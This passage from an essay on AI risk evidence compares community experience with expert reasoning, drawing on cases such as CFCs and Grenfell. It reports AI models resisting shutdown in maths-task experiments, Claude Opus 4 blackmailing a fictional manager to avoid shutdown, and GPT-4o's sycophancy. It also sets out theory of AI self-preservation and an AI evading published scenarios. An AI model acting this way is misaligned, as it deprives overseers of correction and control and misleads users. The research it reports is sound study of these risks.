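Institutions' track records also go out of date. People in the focus groups thought officials had learned nothing from BSE, but Britain set up an independent Food Standards Agency in 2000 and the European Union created its own food safety authority two years later. Someone still judging food regulation by the events of 1996 might have been unfair to both. But institutions don't always change. In Inside Housing's *Ed Daffarn* (2026), Daffarn says that "nothing, or so little" has changed for social housing tenants since the fire.

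### AI developers and regulators

Few people know an AI company the way Daffarn knew his landlord. Some users have lost an account and found no human to appeal to, but most people know the companies only from the news. Such knowledge can be useful evidence about how a company would treat a warning, though it isn't unique to affected communities.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. It went ahead because its other tests looked good and the users who had tried the model liked it. It began to withdraw the update three days later, after users complained. OpenAI later said that going ahead had been the wrong decision and promised to give such concerns more weight.

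In this case, favourable numbers outweighed a vague warning from people with relevant experience, as the members of a claimants' union might have predicted. But public complaints worked faster than they ever did at Grenfell. They worked because anyone talking to the model could see the flattery. Users might never notice a model that was hiding its aims or helping someone make a weapon.

OpenAI also has a separate procedure for severe risks, with its own tests and thresholds, so *w* is less than 1. But *w* is probably well above the airline's figure, because the same executives decide on releases and face the same competitors, and no outside body examines AI models as thoroughly as regulators examine aircraft. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and this is more direct evidence because it concerns how the company handled a security failure by its own agents.

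Another safeguard is the publication of safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report and published one about three weeks later, which critics found thin. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international commitment, which Google denied. Outsiders in this position resemble Daffarn, who remembered receiving only one of the tower's fire risk assessments, and only because he had asked for it. They have reason to be suspicious when a company is slow to share its tests, but they can't tell from the delay what the tests would have shown.

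It makes sense to be equally careful in judging regulators by their records. In early January 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Women who found such pictures of themselves know first-hand how quickly X and Ofcom act on a visible harm that is already a scandal. That experience is weaker evidence of how either would treat a private warning about a harm that had not happened yet.

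The way Britain's AI Security Institute treats people's everyday problems with AI could mislead them about how it handles new risks. When the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Someone who had lost a job to a biased algorithm would get little help there. She might reasonably resent that, but she would be wrong to infer that the institute was careless about weapons, because it had set her problem aside to spend more time on such risks.

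Past experience is likely to carry over best to the organisations that would respond to an AI disaster, because they would do much of the same work as before. When the Eaton fire struck Los Angeles County in January 2025, western Altadena received no evacuation order until about nine hours after the fire began, and nearly all the people who died were there. If someone used AI to help release a poisonous gas in the same county, officials would probably have to rely on many of the same alerts. Residents of west Altadena know which warnings reached them, when they came and which neighbours never got one, and planners could use this knowledge without asking them about AI.

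## How anyone learns of harms no one has experienced

Residents of west Altadena have lived through an evacuation that went wrong, but nobody, including the people who build AI systems, has lived through a permanent loss of control of them. So the four-step argument singles out communities only if specialists can learn about a harm before anyone experiences it. They can, by working out from theory what a new thing is likely to do, though this has sometimes worked extremely well and sometimes failed badly.

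### A harm that chemists found first

In 1971 and 1972 the British scientist James Lovelock sailed to Antarctica and back with a sensitive detector and found traces of a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) in the air all the way. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. Lovelock wrote in 1973 that the traces posed "no conceivable hazard". People had used these gases for about forty years, and they weren't poisonous and didn't burn, so nothing in anyone's experience suggested they were dangerous.

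Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleague Mario Molina asked where the gas would end up. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere and don't dissolve in rain, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. There the sun's ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them apart, which releases chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) can then destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

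Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland published their prediction in June 1974 without having measured anything in the stratosphere themselves.

Asking people about their lives could not have revealed that spray cans could damage the ozone layer. Someone using hairspray in 1974 couldn't feel any effect on the ozone layer, and a person who later developed skin cancer couldn't have traced it to a spray can.

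In 1975 scientists sent instruments into the stratosphere on balloons and found CFCs breaking down there much as Molina and Rowland had expected. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had detected a clear loss of ozone. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s.

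This was far worse than chemists had predicted. They had expected the world to lose a few per cent of its ozone over many decades, and their models left out reactions on the icy clouds that form over Antarctica in winter. An American satellite had recorded the low values too, but its data-processing software flagged them as suspect. In 1987 researchers flew a plane into the ozone hole and found that chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose sharply just where ozone fell, which left little doubt about the cause. Molina and Rowland had identified it 11 years before anyone reported the hole, but scientists learned how bad the damage was only because people had kept taking the same measurement in the same place since the 1950s.

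### A harm that physicists ruled out

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley to plan the first atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Each fusion would release energy and heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the world. No one had seen anything like this, and they couldn't safely test whether it would happen.

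Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, soon concluded that it would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a report dated 1946, a year after the first test. A fire of this kind can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. They therefore calculated a safety factor:

*S* = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

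If *S* is above 1, the fire goes out. The physicists didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate much higher than they thought realistic. Even then, the lowest value of *S* was about 1.6, at a temperature that would take a far bigger bomb than any they were considering.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" didn't depend on knowing how often atmospheres catch fire, so its conclusion wasn't limited by the high upper bound on risk that comes from observing only five years without an incident. The paper still described further work as highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

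A later calculation by American bomb designers shows why the physicists were right to be cautious. In 1954 the designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual figure was 15 million. They had assumed that the main form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it took part in a reaction they had overlooked. Fallout reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord contrasts the physicists, who assumed the worst about a reaction they knew they didn't understand, with the designers, who didn't realise there was anything to be pessimistic about.

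### The prediction that AI systems would resist shutdown

Theorists predicted one feature of loss of control, resistance to shutdown, long before anyone could test for it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would tend to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 and again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would have a reason to avoid shutdown. Neither argument assumes that the system fears death or values its own existence.

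A little algebra makes the logic clearer. Suppose an AI agent expects to achieve an amount *U* of its goal if it keeps running and *P* if someone presses its shutdown button. The probability of a press is *g* if the agent does nothing and *f*, which is lower, if it interferes. What it gains by interfering is:

[(1 − *f*)*U* + *fP*] − [(1 − *g*)*U* + *gP*] = (*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*)

This is positive whenever *U* is greater than *P*, whatever the goal is. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result from six assumptions about an agent's preferences. One is that the agent cares only about the results of its actions and doesn't mind having tampered with the button, though an agent that did mind might leave the button alone.

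Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this reasoning falls well short of showing that people could not stop an AI system from causing a catastrophe. His dog drops something disgusting when he asks, though it would otherwise prefer to eat it. An AI agent might likewise prefer to continue a task unless someone asks it to stop. It might also have many goals, including respect for what people want. Because a catastrophe would get in the way of many goals, an agent that resists shutdown during a harmless task might not resist when continuing would be disastrous.

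No AI system was capable enough for a meaningful test when Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments, but by 2025 several were. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiment Thorstad describes, gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it was told that the next use of the command would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

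The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they explained that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. When they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, the figure fell to 2%.

The models may only have been trying to finish the maths. Thorstad finds the basic result unsurprising because the researchers had told the models to complete a task. But this explanation is close to what Omohundro predicted, because his chess robot also resists in order to finish its task.

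A more serious alternative explanation is that the models misunderstood the request. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with three models and told them that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. Resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. That information should have increased resistance if a model was trying to preserve itself, but might not have if it was only trying to complete the task, because its replacement could solve the maths problems.

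In a second experiment from 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that a manager planned to shut it down at 5pm and that he was having an affair. In one version of the test, it threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. It may have treated the scenario as a story, since the emails made blackmail such an obvious option. To check this, the researchers asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the manager in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This is evidence against the idea that it was only playing along, though a model's stated beliefs may not drive its behaviour.

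These experiments confirm part of the prediction. Some 2025 models resisted shutdown in some situations without being trained to, and clear instructions removed nearly all the resistance in the maths test. None of the tasks put people in real danger, so the experiments don't show what a much more capable system would do with a lot at stake. Still, Omohundro had no experience of disobedient machines to draw on, and he described what to look for about 17 years before researchers could test for it.

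### Writing disasters down in advance

Omohundro's paper presented one person's idea. Carpenter and colleagues want institutions to produce such ideas routinely, through a process they call dark speculation. Their model sorts catastrophes into unimagined, imagined and observed, and the aim is to imagine as many as possible before they happen.

They want to counter the mistake Kates found on flood plains, where people treated the worst flood on record as the worst possible. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet.

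They modelled the process on an exercise that the US Treasury runs for insurers. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11am on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium about 10 km downwind. No such attack has ever happened, but the scenario is specific enough for an insurer to look up which of its customers are in the area and estimate their losses.

Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. One group would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. The first group would then publish the story with a revised estimate of the total risk, and the process would repeat.

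They use a mathematical model to compare this with relying on observed events. Let λ be the yearly rate at which the underwriters expect an imagined catastrophe to occur, and ξ the average loss when it does. An analyst who doesn't speculate takes account of the catastrophe only with probability π, so the average error in her estimate is:

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

Suppose the underwriters expect a catastrophe that causes $400 billion in losses once in 200 years, which is an expected loss of $2 billion a year. If π is 0.25, the analyst's estimate is too low by $1.5 billion a year on average.

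The result depends heavily on the assumption that the underwriters are right on average. If they are, anyone who leaves out part of their figure will underestimate the risk. But if the true rate is once in 20,000 years, the expected loss is $20 million a year. The underwriters' figure is then a hundred times too high, and someone who ignored the scenario completely would be closer to the truth.

Carpenter and colleagues discuss this danger, and keep the two groups separate partly so that the underwriters can be sceptical of a frightening story. That seems sensible, but underwriters are used to correcting their estimates against insurance claims, and there are none for an AI takeover.

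The model also leaves out gradual changes, so it would miss a slow decline in human control. It treats catastrophes as independent, although one may well set off another. An AI system trying to avoid detection might also read the published scenarios and choose something that wasn't in them. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, but this would make them harder to share and check.

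They also expect scenario writers to favour events that are dramatic or familiar to them, and recommend varied teams. One of their examples suggests who could help. In it, an attacker uses an AI system's advice to make a nerve agent and leaves it on New York subway trains in the morning rush hour. Nobody thinks the attacker's gloves and mask are odd, because it is winter. The subway closes two hours after the attack begins, after 5,000 people have ridden in the affected cars.

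A chemist can judge the first part of that story, but a subway worker would know better than a chemist or an underwriter whether it would take two hours to close the network after passengers began to collapse. The death toll depends a good deal on how long that takes.

Organisations rarely get as far as writing such stories. According to Ziosi and colleagues, methods for anticipating misuse of the most advanced AI systems are still immature, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse these systems.

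### How good the experts' forecasts are

AI experts have one recent forecasting record that people can check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, with events they expected within six months typically taking six to 18 months.

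Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies were at $100 billion by July. Todd had expected faster progress than most and still underestimated it. In March 2025 he expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

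In his own forecast, Todd named four techniques behind recent progress and argued that all four would keep working, and so far they have. He also extended existing trends to get specific numbers, which were too low. One forecaster's results can't show which approach is better in general. But superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, and that habit may have hurt them here.

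This is evidence that experts know something about AI that other people don't. But the forecasts were about test scores and revenue, and someone could predict both perfectly without knowing whether a model would resist shutdown. Company leaders also have a reason to promise fast progress, so they would look like good forecasters whenever progress was fast.

There is no such record for harms that have never happened. The best substitute is to ask many experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272, who thought that 18 of 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. Their average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17% for AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. With practical, cost-effective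 precautions, the averages were 12%, 12% and 9%.

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read each other's answers and then revise their own. This helps clear up misunderstandings, but it can't show whether the group is right. The researchers write that the numbers summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

Several features of the study make the numbers hard to interpret:

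- A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so two experts could give the same rating while imagining very different events.
- The experts may have had different pathways in mind for the same risk, and different precautions.
- They rated severity only for risks in their own field, and people may choose to study a risk because it already worries them.
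- Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the gap may come from a stricter definition, since one of them required 800 million deaths.

Combining the ratings as if the risks were independent would also be a mistake, because one event, such as a cyberattack by a model with dangerous capabilities, could count under several headings. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, but overlap would lower that figure. The researchers didn't estimate the combined chance, and they warn against inferring a high one from their results.

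The experts judged that AI users and other affected people were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and that developers and governments were the most responsible for addressing them. The panelists themselves were professionals. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, mentions professors, policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies.

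### A narrow group with a large subject

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that this kind of narrowness distorts the whole study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from a few very rich donors. Under Bostrom's influential definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived well for a billion years without much new technology, because humanity would have failed to reach its potential. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree.

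That complaint is about values, and it supports people's right to a say in which futures are worth protecting. Their other complaints are about knowledge. Anyone estimating the chance of extinction has to imagine how it would happen. When there is little evidence, they argue, the estimate will reflect the researchers' own preferences, biases and imagination. They think researchers often rank AI above climate change because nobody has enough data to rule out the stories about AI.

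This warning is fair, and it applies to the Delphi ratings. But governments following a rule that favoured risks with more data behind them would have ignored CFCs in 1974. Molina and Rowland's prediction deserved attention because other chemists could test each step separately, in a laboratory or with a balloon. Researchers have started to test the shutdown prediction in the same way, but not most of the longer pathways from there to extinction.

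Cremer and Kemp also object that the field concentrates on hazards and neglects how exposed and vulnerable people are. A fairly small volcanic eruption could cause a catastrophe if it hit critical ports and cables. Responses to a threat can also do harm. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments could use more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. Experience is relevant here because people who have lived under a state of emergency know something about how officials might use the threat of an AI catastrophe, which a theorist who looks only at the AI system will miss.

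Their remedy is to bring in people who think differently. They rely partly on work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individuals. However, this result assumes that everyone can recognise a better answer once somebody finds it. That is often true when the problem is a faulty evacuation plan, but much less so when the question is what a future AI system will want, because not even experts can check the answer yet.

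### Who has the means to reason about mechanisms

Lovelock and Molina were both experts, but they disagreed because Lovelock judged CFCs by the lack of harm so far, while Molina worked out what the molecules would do next. Both specialists and ordinary people can make Lovelock's mistake, as the engineers who trusted their levees did. The difference between extrapolating from past events and reasoning about mechanisms therefore matters more than the difference between experts and ordinary people.

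Communities are on both sides of that divide too. The Cumbrian farmers were reasoning about a mechanism when they explained why penned sheep would do badly. Members of a claimants' union would be doing the same if they asked what a laboratory's staff stood to lose by ignoring a complaint. In both cases, experience has taught people how something works, which is more useful in a new situation than a memory of how bad things once got.

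The divide isn't perfectly sharp. Molina and Rowland needed other people's measurements, and the mechanism they described had a gap that only the records from Halley Bay revealed. Extrapolation also works well as long as the underlying mechanism stays the same.

But not everyone is equally able to reason about every mechanism. The chemistry of CFCs was published in journals, so a well-trained chemist anywhere could have done the calculation. Testing whether a new AI model will resist shutdown takes technical skill, money and permission to use the model. Schlatter and colleagues could do this from outside the AI companies because the models they tested were already being sold. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. A company's own engineers can also examine a model's training and read its reasoning, as OpenAI could after the attack on Hugging Face. The drivers,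 tenants and nurses have none of this access, and their expertise doesn't cover how models work internally.

These people do know how organisations have treated their warnings. Asking them about that is much cheaper for a company than having them test its model.
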